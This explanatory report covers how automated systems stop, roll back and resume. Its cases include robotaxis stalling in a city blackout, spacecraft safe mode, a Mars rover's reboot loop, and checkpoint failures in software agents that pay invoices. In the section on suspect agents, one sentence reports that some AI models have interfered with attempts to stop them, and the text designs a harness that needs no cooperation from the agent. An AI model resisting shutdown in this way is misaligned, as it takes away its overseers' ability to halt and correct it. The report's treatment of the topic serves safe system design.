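Regulators have not settled this question. A draft UN regulation on automated driving will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Proposed guidance for it, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in lane as a possible outcome. Another proposal, SAE International's *ADS* (2026), notes that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place.

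The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets an operator, in the vehicle or elsewhere, ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator doesn't drive, so this works only if the automated system can still move the vehicle safely.

The EU definition, like J3016's, refers to the risk of a crash. A car that blocks an ambulance can cause serious harm without a crash.

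### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's robotaxis responded. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a surge of requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

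A small rise in requests can produce long waits once all the staff are busy. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute per request, so they can answer 600 an hour. At 500 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 900, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and a car that asks for help at the end of the first hour waits half an hour. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones. Waiting for confirmation was a reasonable rule for one car at one intersection, but during the power cut many cars needed help at the same time.

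According to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, and someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

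Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, before the hearing, Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Three known cases are consistent with that, but the full extent of the disruption is unclear. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker served.

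Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote workers who treat each car separately may then answer requests from cars that can't move while the car at the front is still waiting for help.

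During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the software to give the cars information about regional outages and make them cross intersections with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training, started sorting problems by urgency, and set up a communication line that stays open during large events.

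California also changed its rules, and companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization", according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The reports must include how long the stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. The term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocked a lane for half an hour while waiting for a remote answer and then drove on would apparently not count. The state can now also limit a company's fleet size or area of operation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

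Waymo's cars have blocked traffic since then for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge in San Francisco during the holiday. When heavy rain flooded streets on November 18, Waymo reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still stopped on the streets, but reducing the fleet early leaves fewer cars to rescue and is close to what Koopman had recommended.

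### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft far from Earth has to stop without help, because a reply by radio can take hours. Its fault-protection software checks for problems such as a computer crash, low power, a wrong orientation or a long period without a signal from Earth. If switching to a spare part doesn't solve the problem, the software puts the craft into safe mode.

A spacecraft in safe mode abandons its planned commands and usually turns off its science instruments. It keeps its main or backup computer, heaters, radio and orientation control on. A solar-powered craft turns its panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. If it switched everything off, it could freeze or lose contact for good.

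A spacecraft can enter safe mode by itself, but it normally needs a command from controllers on Earth to resume its work. The controllers first look for the cause in the data it sends back. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing old data and storing commands for the flyby at the same time. The probe switched to its backup computer, and controllers lost contact for 81 minutes. A message to the probe and its reply took about nine hours in total. NASA traced the fault to the timing of the commands, and the probe returned to its science work on July 7.

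Waiting three days for permission was acceptable because little could happen to the probe in empty space, but a Waymo car that waits at an intersection holds up everyone behind it. Spacecraft can't always wait either. If a probe shuts down its engine while braking into orbit around a planet, it may fly past, so engineers usually have it switch to spare parts and carry on during such maneuvers.

### Stopping a software agent in order

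A software agent has no momentum, but work it has started can continue after it stops. Temporal gives a workflow time to clean up when it is cancelled but not when it is terminated, a difference similar to that between category 1 and category 0 stops.

Suppose the finance manager cancels the invoice task on Wednesday. The agent has paid 25 invoices and is in the middle of paying the 26th, and three helper agents are preparing the other 14. An orderly stop could go like this:

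1. The harness marks the task as canceled and refuses to start any new payment or helper. If it began by listing the helpers to stop, one of them could start another helper after the list was complete.
2. The agent continues to the next safe point, which is a place between steps where nothing is half done. It can stop after comparing an invoice with an order, but not between sending a payment and recording it. The harness therefore treats those two actions as one step.
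3. The harness passes the cancellation to the three helpers, which pass it to any helpers of their own. Each confirms that it has stopped. After 30 seconds, the harness ends any that haven't replied and marks their last actions as uncertain.
4. The harness releases the agent's locks and withdraws its logins.
5. The manager receives a report that lists the 26 paid invoices, the 14 unpaid ones and anything uncertain.

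Without the first and third steps, canceling the main agent would have little effect, because the helpers could still pay all 14 remaining invoices. The bank may also have scheduled payments that will go out unless someone cancels them. Reversing payments that have already gone out is a separate task.

A lock prevents two people or programs from changing the same record at once. If an agent crashes while it holds the lock on invoice 26, the manager can't correct that invoice. One remedy is to make the lock expire after, say, five minutes unless the agent renews it. But an agent that has only frozen may resume after six minutes and write to a record that someone else is now editing. The accounting system can prevent this by giving each new holder of the lock a higher number and rejecting changes that carry a lower one.

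The harness should remove the agent's permission to make payments first and keep its read-only access until the report is finished. If the harness withdraws all the logins at once, nobody working through the agent's tools can check whether the bank accepted the last payment. A paused agent that can still make payments is like a machine after a category 2 stop. This is fine while the manager looks at an odd invoice, but risky if the agent itself is under suspicion.

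### When the system itself may be at fault

An orderly stop gives the system time to act, which is a problem if the system itself has gone wrong. Suppose the agent may be paying a fraudster. Stopping it immediately would prevent the $1,200 payment it is working on, but the manager would then have to spend ten minutes, worth $10, sorting out muddled records. If the company could not recover the money, an immediate stop would be better whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 120.

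The balance is different if the agent is halfway through moving the company's accounts to a new database. Suppose stopping midway would cause damage that costs $5,000 to repair, while letting a faulty agent finish would add at most $500 of damage. The agent should then finish the move, even if the agent is almost certainly faulty.

Two accidents described by the California Assembly Transportation Committee show how either kind of stop can go wrong. In 2021, the diagnostic software in a Pony.ai test car apparently flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a street sign. In 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had misjudged the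 collision and tried to pull over.

The Pony.ai car needed something that could still steer and brake after the driving system had shut down. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, because its next move was based on an incorrect assessment of the accident. California now requires manufacturers to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop if its automated system can't reach a minimal risk condition.

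A software agent's harness can combine an immediate stop with an orderly one. If an agent that makes payments is suspect, the harness cuts off its access to payments at once. A separate, ordinary program then checks the last payment with the bank, releases the agent's locks and writes the report. Neither step needs the agent's cooperation, which matters because some models have interfered with attempts to stop them.

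Outsiders can also exploit a system that stops immediately. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. If the invoice agent shut down completely whenever an invoice looked suspicious, one supplier could hold up payments to all the others. When only one invoice looks suspicious, the harness can block that payment and let the rest continue. It can shut the agent down completely only when there are signs that the agent itself is at fault.

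## What does a reset restore, and what does it leave behind?

A reset can restore only what somebody has saved and can change back. The saved record is a checkpoint, and returning to it is a rollback. Suppose the harness saves the invoice agent's notes on Tuesday evening, after 20 payments, and the agent crashes on Wednesday, after five more. A rollback restores the notes listing 20 payments, but the money for the last five has left the company's account. If the agent continues from those notes, it will treat five paid invoices as unpaid.

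### Consistent snapshots

A checkpoint can be wrong even if each part was accurate when recorded, because the parts may come from different moments. Suppose the invoice agent and a helper each hold $10 of the $20 budget, and the agent passes $5 to the helper. If the harness records the agent's balance before the transfer and the helper's balance after it, the checkpoint contains $10 + $15 = $25. Restoring it would give them $5 more than the budget allows.

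In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport worked out which snapshots are safe in a system with many parts, and *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A snapshot is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes the events that caused that event. If the snapshot includes the helper receiving the $5, it must also include the agent sending it. It is harmless if the agent has sent the money and the helper has not yet received it. The balances are then $5 and $10, and the snapshot only needs to include the $5 still on its way.

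Chandy and Lamport also showed how to take a consistent snapshot without halting the system. One part records its state, then sends a marker to every part it communicates with before sending anything else. A part that receives its first marker immediately records its state and sends out its own markers. If a message arrives after the recipient has recorded its state but before the sender's marker arrives, the snapshot lists the message as in transit. In the example, if the agent records $10 and then sends the marker followed by the $5, the helper receives the marker first and records $10, so the total is right. The method requires messages to arrive in the order they were sent.

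Agents allow a simpler method because they already pause between tool calls while the model writes its next output. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for running calls to finish, blocks new ones, freezes the agent's programs and saves everything together.

Rolling back an agent after a crash does not reverse the payments it has made. The bank's records stay as they are, and the suppliers who were paid may already have spent the money. Similarly, a rollback can delete the agent's copy of a sent email but not the recipient's. The recovery boundary separates what a rollback restores from what it leaves unchanged, and a change beyond that boundary, such as a payment, is an external effect.

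### Where the boundary runs

Wu, Li and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and found that the systems draw the boundary between what they restore and what they leave behind in one of three places. The table gives the five systems the researchers then tested. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, with its own files and programs, where an agent can work.

| Boundary | Systems | A rollback restores | It leaves as they are |
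|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | The conversation, task progress and intermediate results | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files, and some or all of the conversation | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project, outside services |
| Whole machine | E2B | All files, memory and running programs in the sandbox | Anything stored outside the sandbox, outside services |

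A reset may restore less than its name suggests. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 megabytes. If the invoice agent kept its payments in a 12-megabyte spreadsheet, a rollback to Tuesday would restore the smaller files but leave the spreadsheet at Wednesday's version. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so a user who chooses the wrong option can end up with Tuesday's files and Wednesday's conversation.

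### Five ways a rollback can go wrong

A rollback can work as designed and still put an agent in a situation that no uninterrupted run could have produced. For example, an agent might remove malicious code from a project, scan the cleaned files and note that they passed. If a rollback then restores the infected files but leaves the notes unchanged, the agent may rely on the scan of the cleaned files and release the infected version as verified.

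Wu, Li and colleagues distinguish five types of failure. The last column gives the share of test runs in which each type occurred.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state: the checkpoint omits something the agent relies on | The notes call a configuration file checked, but a crash has replaced the file with an unchecked template | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint: the saved parts come from different moments | The conversation records that the tests passed, but the files date from before the repair | 28.2% |
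| External mismatch: the outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A saved list of current employees includes someone who has since left | 11.4% |
| Different replay: a repeated step turns out differently | A random choice of tests caught a defect the first time and misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect: the agent loses its record of something it did | The agent creates a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it | 2.3% |

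The tests used 347 tasks, 241 from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes tests with operating systems, databases and a simulated household. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4 did each task in all five systems, for 1,735 runs. In each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery function and repeated the steps that followed. They did this three times when looking for replays that differed. Other language-model agents identified the failures. The researchers also labeled every run by hand and found that 98.7% of the failures these agents reported were real.

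The percentages don't measure how often rollbacks ruin a task. A discrepancy counted if it involved something that could make the task fail or change its outcome, even if it didn't in that run. Every run also included a rollback, which ordinary use may rarely need. But the discrepancies can do harm. The researchers picked 30 and turned all of them into working attacks.

The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is low mainly because most of the chosen tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few had lasting effects on outside services. An invoice agent has such an effect every time it pays a supplier, so a company that uses one can't take reassurance from this figure.

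The results differ sharply by recovery boundary. Each row of the next table covers 347 runs.

| System | Incomplete | Inconsistent | External mismatch | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

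Saving the files as well as the conversation reduced the first problem only a little. It also introduced the second, because Hermes and Cline can restore the files and the conversation to different moments. Saving the whole machine removed both problems, but half of E2B's runs still went differently the second time. The systems also save at different points, so the table should not be read as a ranking. CrewAI, for example, had no external mismatches because it saved its checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything external.

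Part of the trouble is the wording of the saved notes. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where somebody read them. The most common were "now" (222 uses) and "current state" (178). If the invoice agent writes "Hadley Paper's account number is correct now" on Tuesday, and a rollback restores the note on Thursday, the note appears to be about Thursday. "Correct at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday" would remain true. Vague notes also made replays more likely to diverge, for instance when a note didn't say whether to edit a file or inspect it first.

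### Saving the whole machine

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the machine's state an agent needs restored after a crash. They took 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, all of which their agents could solve, and replayed recorded runs with one crash at a random point. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 8–13% of runs, depending on the agent. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28–42%. Neither restores running programs, so the conversation may record that the agent started a database server when no server is running. On SWE-bench, where only the final code repair counts, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every run.

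A live model can repair some of the damage, but it can also add to it. In a smaller test with 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, restoring only the conversation worked for 6% of tasks in replay and 28% with a live model. Restoring the files too worked for 48% in replay but 34% with a live model. The agent sometimes detected that something was missing, and its attempts to fix this disturbed the rest of the work.

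Saving everything after every step solves the problem but takes time. With 96 sandboxes on one computer, it made Terminal-Bench runs take up to 3.78 times as long. Wu, Chang and colleagues built Crab, a system that watches the operating system for lasting changes and saves only what has changed, mostly while the model is writing. Up to 87% of steps needed no checkpoint. Every crashed run recovered correctly, and the runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without crashes or checkpoints.

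Restarting each task from the beginning was also correct every time, though it took up to 1.67 times as long on SWE-bench. This worked because the benchmarks score only what is inside the sandbox. An invoice agent that restarted this way could pay the same invoices twice.

Crab has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a crash interrupts a command from an agent outside the sandbox, Crab restores the last checkpoint and issues the command again, which hides the crash from the agent. This works well for a command that compiles a program, but if the command had already sent a payment, Crab could send the payment again.

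### Paying the same invoice twice

For the invoice agent, the failure would go like this:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint. The manager has approved invoice 17, for $1,200, and the agent has not yet paid it.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank accepts it.
3. The agent crashes before it can record the payment.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved and unpaid.
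5. The agent sends another $1,200.

Wu, Li and colleagues produced this failure in LangGraph, with a workflow in which a single step sent the payment and fetched the receipt. LangGraph saves its progress only when a step finishes, so when the receipt failed to arrive, the whole step ran again and sent a second payment under the same approval.

Recording the payment before sending it does not solve the problem, because if the agent crashes in between, the restored notes list the invoice as paid and Hadley Paper never gets its money. The researchers built 96 workflows in both orders and caused a failure between the two actions each time.

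| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These numbers are so high because the failure always came at the worst moment, between making a payment and recording it. In ordinary use that gap may last a fraction of a second, so few crashes would fall into it, but switching the order of the two steps doesn't close it. An agent that pays first will find "unpaid" in its notes whether it crashed just before or just after the payment, and one that records first will find "paid" in both cases. Neither can tell from its own notes whether the payment went through, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

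If nothing better is available, the company can choose the less harmful mistake. Recording a payment before sending it is probably safer, because a supplier who hasn't been paid will usually complain, whereas one who has been paid twice may not. Sending a meeting reminder twice is better than not sending it.

Developers can't assume that their framework prevents completed work from being repeated. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a planned pause for approval, but it did repeat work after a crash. CrewAI's documentation says it resumes "without re-running completed work", yet in the tests it re-ran completed steps, including ones with external effects. LlamaIndex's documentation says that earlier work may run again and that developers must make the repetition safe.

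A single approval can also cause several payments without a crash. In another of Khan's tests, several processes picked up the same waiting approval at once, and in 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. The fix was to make each process claim the approval in shared storage before acting, which let only one proceed.

### Making a repeat harmless

The most direct remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the result of the first without moving money again. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the restored agent can safely repeat it.

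The key has to be the same after the crash as before it. If the agent generates the key when it sends the request, the rollback erases it and the repeat goes out under a new one. The harness should save the key before sending the payment, or derive it from something fixed, such as the invoice number. But a key based only on the invoice number would also block the second payment if the company pays an invoice in two installments.

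Khan proves that some identifier of this kind is necessary. Suppose a system receives the same approval twice. The second copy may be an accidental repeat, which the system should ignore, or a deliberate request to repeat the step, which it should obey. If nothing distinguishes the two cases, the system has to treat them alike and will get one wrong. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the system ignores the second copy with probability p, it is right about accidental repeats with probability p and about deliberate requests with probability at most 1 − p, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

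Idempotency keys prevent repeated actions only if the service accepts them and stores them for long enough. If a bank deletes keys after a day, a payment made just before a crash on Friday will go through again when the agent retries it on Monday.

### Keeping a record outside the agent

A durable effect record is a log that a rollback leaves unchanged. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping one between the agent and its tools to record every irreversible call. After a rollback, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent requests the same payment again, the software returns the recorded response without sending the call. If the amount or recipient has changed, the software blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier entry and requires it to declare that it is starting a new branch of the work.

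The comparison is necessary because a language model may write a request differently the second time. The new request may have a different time stamp or reference number, which shouldn't matter, or a different amount, which should. But the model that makes the comparison can be wrong. If it mistook a new $1,200 invoice from Hadley Paper for the old one, the new invoice would go unpaid.

The log can also be incomplete if the software crashes after forwarding the payment but before recording the bank's answer. The software can partly solve this by writing two entries, "about to send payment 17" beforehand and "payment 17 accepted" afterwards. If the log contains only the first entry after a crash, the software must check with the bank whether the payment was accepted. This works if the bank offers a way to look up payments and its list is up to date.

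### Transactions and compensation

A database transaction makes several changes take effect together or not at all. If the payment and the record of it were in the same database, a transaction would ensure that a crash left both or neither. But the payment is in the bank's system and the record is in the company's. Protocols exist for committing a change in two systems at once, but both systems have to take part, and a bank is unlikely to keep a transaction open while it waits for a customer's agent to decide.

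When a step has already taken effect, the agent can try to reverse it with another step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this approach for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into short transactions and give each a compensating action that undoes it. If the job fails after the third transaction, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

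Guo and colleagues combine compensation with checkpoints. Their system restores the agent's own files and programs from a snapshot and reverses the agent's changes to an outside database. Before each change, it copies the rows that will be affected, and afterwards it records the identifiers of any new rows. To roll back, it goes through the changes in reverse order, putting old values back and deleting new rows. It blocks any request that it cannot reverse. On 50 database tasks, the system added 3% to the running time.

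The prototype handles only databases, where an old value is easy to put back. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague corrected a supplier's address after the agent had edited it, a rollback could overwrite the correction with the old address.

Compensation is weaker outside a database. The company can ask Hadley Paper to return the second $1,200, but the supplier may take weeks or refuse, and the bank may keep its fee. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has still read the first one. An agent should therefore leave steps it cannot compensate for until the end, when fewer remaining steps can go wrong.

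Few systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found rollback in 27 of them, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Many of the 435 are benchmarks or studies that had no need for rollback, so the share among working products could be higher. But some of the 27 can only correct an agent's own memory or reverse part of a workflow, and even fewer can reverse external effects.

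### Spirit's repeated reboots

A reset fixes a fault only if the fault lies in something the reset discards. On January 21, 2004, less than three weeks after landing on Mars, NASA's rover Spirit began restarting repeatedly. Reeves and Neilson, mission engineers who helped find the cause, describe it in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

Spirit kept its data as files in flash memory, which holds its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, it built an index of these files in its working memory. Because of a design flaw, the index kept the entries of deleted files, so its size depended on the largest number of files that each folder had ever held. Eventually the index used up the working memory, and a program trying to save a new file froze. A health check detected the frozen program and reset the computer. The reset cleared the working memory, but the computer rebuilt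 the same index from flash memory and ran out of working memory again.

Spirit's designers had prepared for repeated resets. The software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two resets and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, to give controllers on Earth time to intervene. The rover also switched between copies of the software at each start, but this did not help because every copy read the same files. Spirit rebooted more than 125 times, according to The Planetary Society's *Spirit is "In Recovery"*.

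The rover also couldn't switch itself off for the night. The shutdown procedure waited, with no time limit, for the file system, which the frozen program had locked. The electronics stayed on and drained the batteries until a separate circuit disconnected them.

The engineers regained control with a built-in emergency command. It started the computer in what they called "crippled mode", in which the software did not use the flash memory and instead set up a small, empty file system in working memory. The command lasted only until the power went off, so the team had to resend it each morning. They recovered what data they could, deleted old files, and finally erased the flash memory and rebuilt its file system. Spirit returned to normal science work 15 Martian days after the trouble began.

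The memory had to be erased because the resets had corrupted the file system. The software had detected the problem and reset the rover, and Reeves said it "behaved exactly as we expected it to" (Rayl, 2004). A software update in April 2004 removed the entries of deleted files at each start and limited how long the shutdown procedure could wait. It also made the rover enter crippled mode automatically after several resets.

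The invoice agent could get into the same kind of loop. If a damaged invoice file crashes it, a rollback restores the queue with that file still at the front, and the agent opens it again. The harness can break the loop by counting the crashes and setting the file aside after the third. It has to keep this count outside the checkpoint, because a rollback would otherwise return it to zero. It also has to keep the record of money spent outside the checkpoint. If every rollback restored the budget to $20, the agent could go on crashing and spending without ever reaching its limit.

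Some memory of failure is useful to the agent too. In Guo and colleagues' system, a rollback restores the files and the database but not the conversation. The harness adds a note about the rollback, describing the restored state and what happened the last time the agent continued from it. Without the note, the agent might rely on files that no longer exist. If the rollback also erased the conversation, the agent might make the same mistake again.

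## How should a task resume when the world has changed?

A restored checkpoint describes the world as it was when the checkpoint was saved, so the system has to check whether the rest of its plan still makes sense before it resumes the task. It can then continue as planned, repair the plan, make a new one, ask someone or abandon the task.

Suppose the invoice agent's computer fails on Thursday afternoon, after 30 payments, and nobody restarts the agent until Monday morning. By then, the Friday deadline has passed, one supplier has sent new bank details, and the finance manager has withdrawn approval for another supplier's invoice. The harness restores Thursday's notes, which contain none of these changes.

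The missed deadline affects all ten unpaid invoices. The literal instruction, "pay them by Friday", is now impossible to follow, so the rules for dropping goals would let the agent give up. But the manager probably still wants the suppliers to be paid, so the agent should ask whether to pay late. If the manager agrees, the agent can treat the invoices separately.

| Decision | When it fits | On Monday |
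|---|---|---|
| Continue | Everything the remaining steps need is still true | Pay the eight invoices whose approvals and bank details haven't changed |
| Repair | One step no longer works, but the others do | Confirm the new bank details by calling a number already on file, then pay |
| Plan afresh | Most of the old steps no longer work | Needed only if, say, the company had changed banks over the weekend |
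| Ask | A person knows or decides something the agent can't | Find out whether late payment is acceptable |
| Abandon | Nobody wants the result any more | Leave the invoice with the withdrawn approval unpaid, and report it |

Some software resumes a task only if nothing has changed. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, resumes an interrupted batch only if the code and environment match those recorded at the start, and it reruns any unfinished episode from the beginning. This rule suits an experiment in a simulated world that the researchers can recreate. An invoice agent with the same rule could never resume, because the bank balance changes every day.

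### Finding the step to resume from

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on this problem around 1970 for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. One program, STRIPS, made the plans, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) point out that a real robot's actions may fail and its sensors may be wrong. Replanning after every step would deal with this, but they considered it too much work. They instead stored each plan in a "triangle table", which records what each step needs and which earlier step provides it.

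PLANEX used the table to find a "kernel" for each step, meaning everything that must be true now for the plan to succeed from that step onwards. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives the rule for working it out. In a plan with n steps, the last kernel, Kₙ₊₁, consists of the facts that make up the goal. The others follow by working backwards:

Kᵢ = needs(i) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − adds(i))

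The kernel for step i contains whatever step i needs, plus whatever the later steps need that step i won't provide. For a single invoice with four steps, the kernels would be:

| Kernel | What must be true now | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The supplier has the money, and the accounts show the payment | None |
| 4 | The supplier has the money | Record the payment |
| 3 | The approval is valid, and the bank details are confirmed | Pay |
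| 2 | The invoice matches the order, and the bank details are confirmed | Request approval |
| 1 | The invoice and order are on file, and the bank details are confirmed | Compare them |

PLANEX tests the kernels from last to first and acts on the first one it finds to be true. If the agent paid an invoice just before the crash, kernel 4 is true and the agent only has to record the payment. If a colleague has paid the invoice and recorded the payment since the crash, kernel 5 is true and the agent has nothing left to do.

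For the supplier with new bank details, no kernel is true. PLANEX would call STRIPS to find a short plan that makes any one of the kernels true, then resume the old plan from that point. The short plan here is a single phone call, after which kernel 3 is true and the agent can pay.

The method handles the withdrawn approval badly. Kernel 2 is true, so the agent would ask the manager to approve an invoice that the manager has just rejected. In the table, a withdrawn approval looks the same as one not yet given. Before looking for the next step, the agent therefore has to check whether anyone still wants the invoice paid.

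The test can also give the wrong answer if the system's information is wrong. Fikes traces an expected run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together, but its map puts one box in the wrong place and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into an unexpected box, corrects its map, finds that two of the boxes are already together and skips that push. It detects the closed door only when it gets there, then plans a route through another room and finishes with the last step of the original plan. A bump does a robot like this little harm, but an invoice agent needs to update its facts before it tests its kernels. If it tests them against Thursday's notes, it may find out about a closed account or a withdrawn approval only after it has tried to pay.

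### Watching the reasons for a plan

A kernel contains only what the current plan needs, so it can't reveal that a better plan has become available. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, deal with this by monitoring the facts that influenced each planning decision, including those that led the planner to reject an alternative. A change in one of these facts can lead to three kinds of revision:

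- **Add:** the plan covers all approved invoices, and the manager approves another one, so the plan needs another payment.
- **Cut:** a colleague pays one of the invoices by hand, so the agent can remove its steps for that invoice.
- **Jump:** the agent chose a slow bank transfer because a faster service was down, and the faster service is working again, so the agent can switch.

Veloso and colleagues tested the idea on small, artificial problems with plans of up to 30 steps. When a shortcut opened up during planning, the program with monitors noticed it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came later. When a fact that the plan depended on became false, the program without monitors produced plans that would not have worked. These changes all came during planning, not after a long stop. Veloso and colleagues also had not yet worked out when a planner should ignore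 a change, which matters because switching plans takes effort too.

Before an agent stops, it can save a list of the facts its plan depends on. When it restarts, it can check whether each fact is still true, since it couldn't monitor them while it was stopped.

### Is repairing a plan easier than replacing it?

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) examined mathematically whether repairing a plan is easier than planning from scratch, as it might seem to be when most of the planning is already done. They studied "conservative" repair, which has to keep as many of the old steps as possible.

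In the worst case, repairing an old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one. In a general model of planning, both tasks are PSPACE-complete, a class of problems thought to be even harder than the NP-complete ones. For some restricted kinds of problem, repair is harder. A program can find a new plan for these in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Conservative repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. This can happen even if the old and new goals differ in a single fact.

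The requirement to keep as many of the old steps as possible makes replanning difficult. A conservative planner must find a plan that works, as it would if it started from scratch, and must also make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old steps. With 20 old steps, there are over a million ways to choose which ones to keep.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, and Nebel and Koehler think it plausible that reuse is sometimes faster. They recommend against conservative repair as a way to save time, but accept it where keeping the old steps matters in itself. For example, if the agent has promised to pay eight suppliers on Monday, the company may want to keep those promises even if a different schedule would be easier to compute.

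Language models can draft a plan for ten invoices in one reply, so keeping an old plan for too long is probably a bigger risk than the computing time needed to make a new one. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by interrupting them during web tasks to add to, revise or withdraw the request. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that no longer fitted the goal. This is a reason to have a restarted agent write a new plan from a checked list of what it has already done, unless very little has changed.

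### Which checkpoint is fit to use?

The newest checkpoint may not be the right one to resume from. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A, then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B. The edit fails a check, and soon afterwards a tool breaks down. Restoring the latest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit, while starting over loses the approved work.

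One proposal is for the system to choose a checkpoint b and a next action r together. It may continue only if current evidence supports using b and the rules allow r from there. Otherwise it has to stop or call for help. The two conditions are separate because a sound checkpoint doesn't make every next step safe. For example, if a tool breaks while sending an approved document to a customer, the document may still be valid, but the tool might already have sent it, so trying again could send it twice.

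Zhang and Liu compared this rule with always restoring the latest checkpoint. In four scripted cases where the latest checkpoint was unfit, the rule gave the correct choice every time and the simpler method never did. In a repeat with 20 documents written by a language model and restored from real files, the rule scored 20 out of 20 and the simpler method scored 0.

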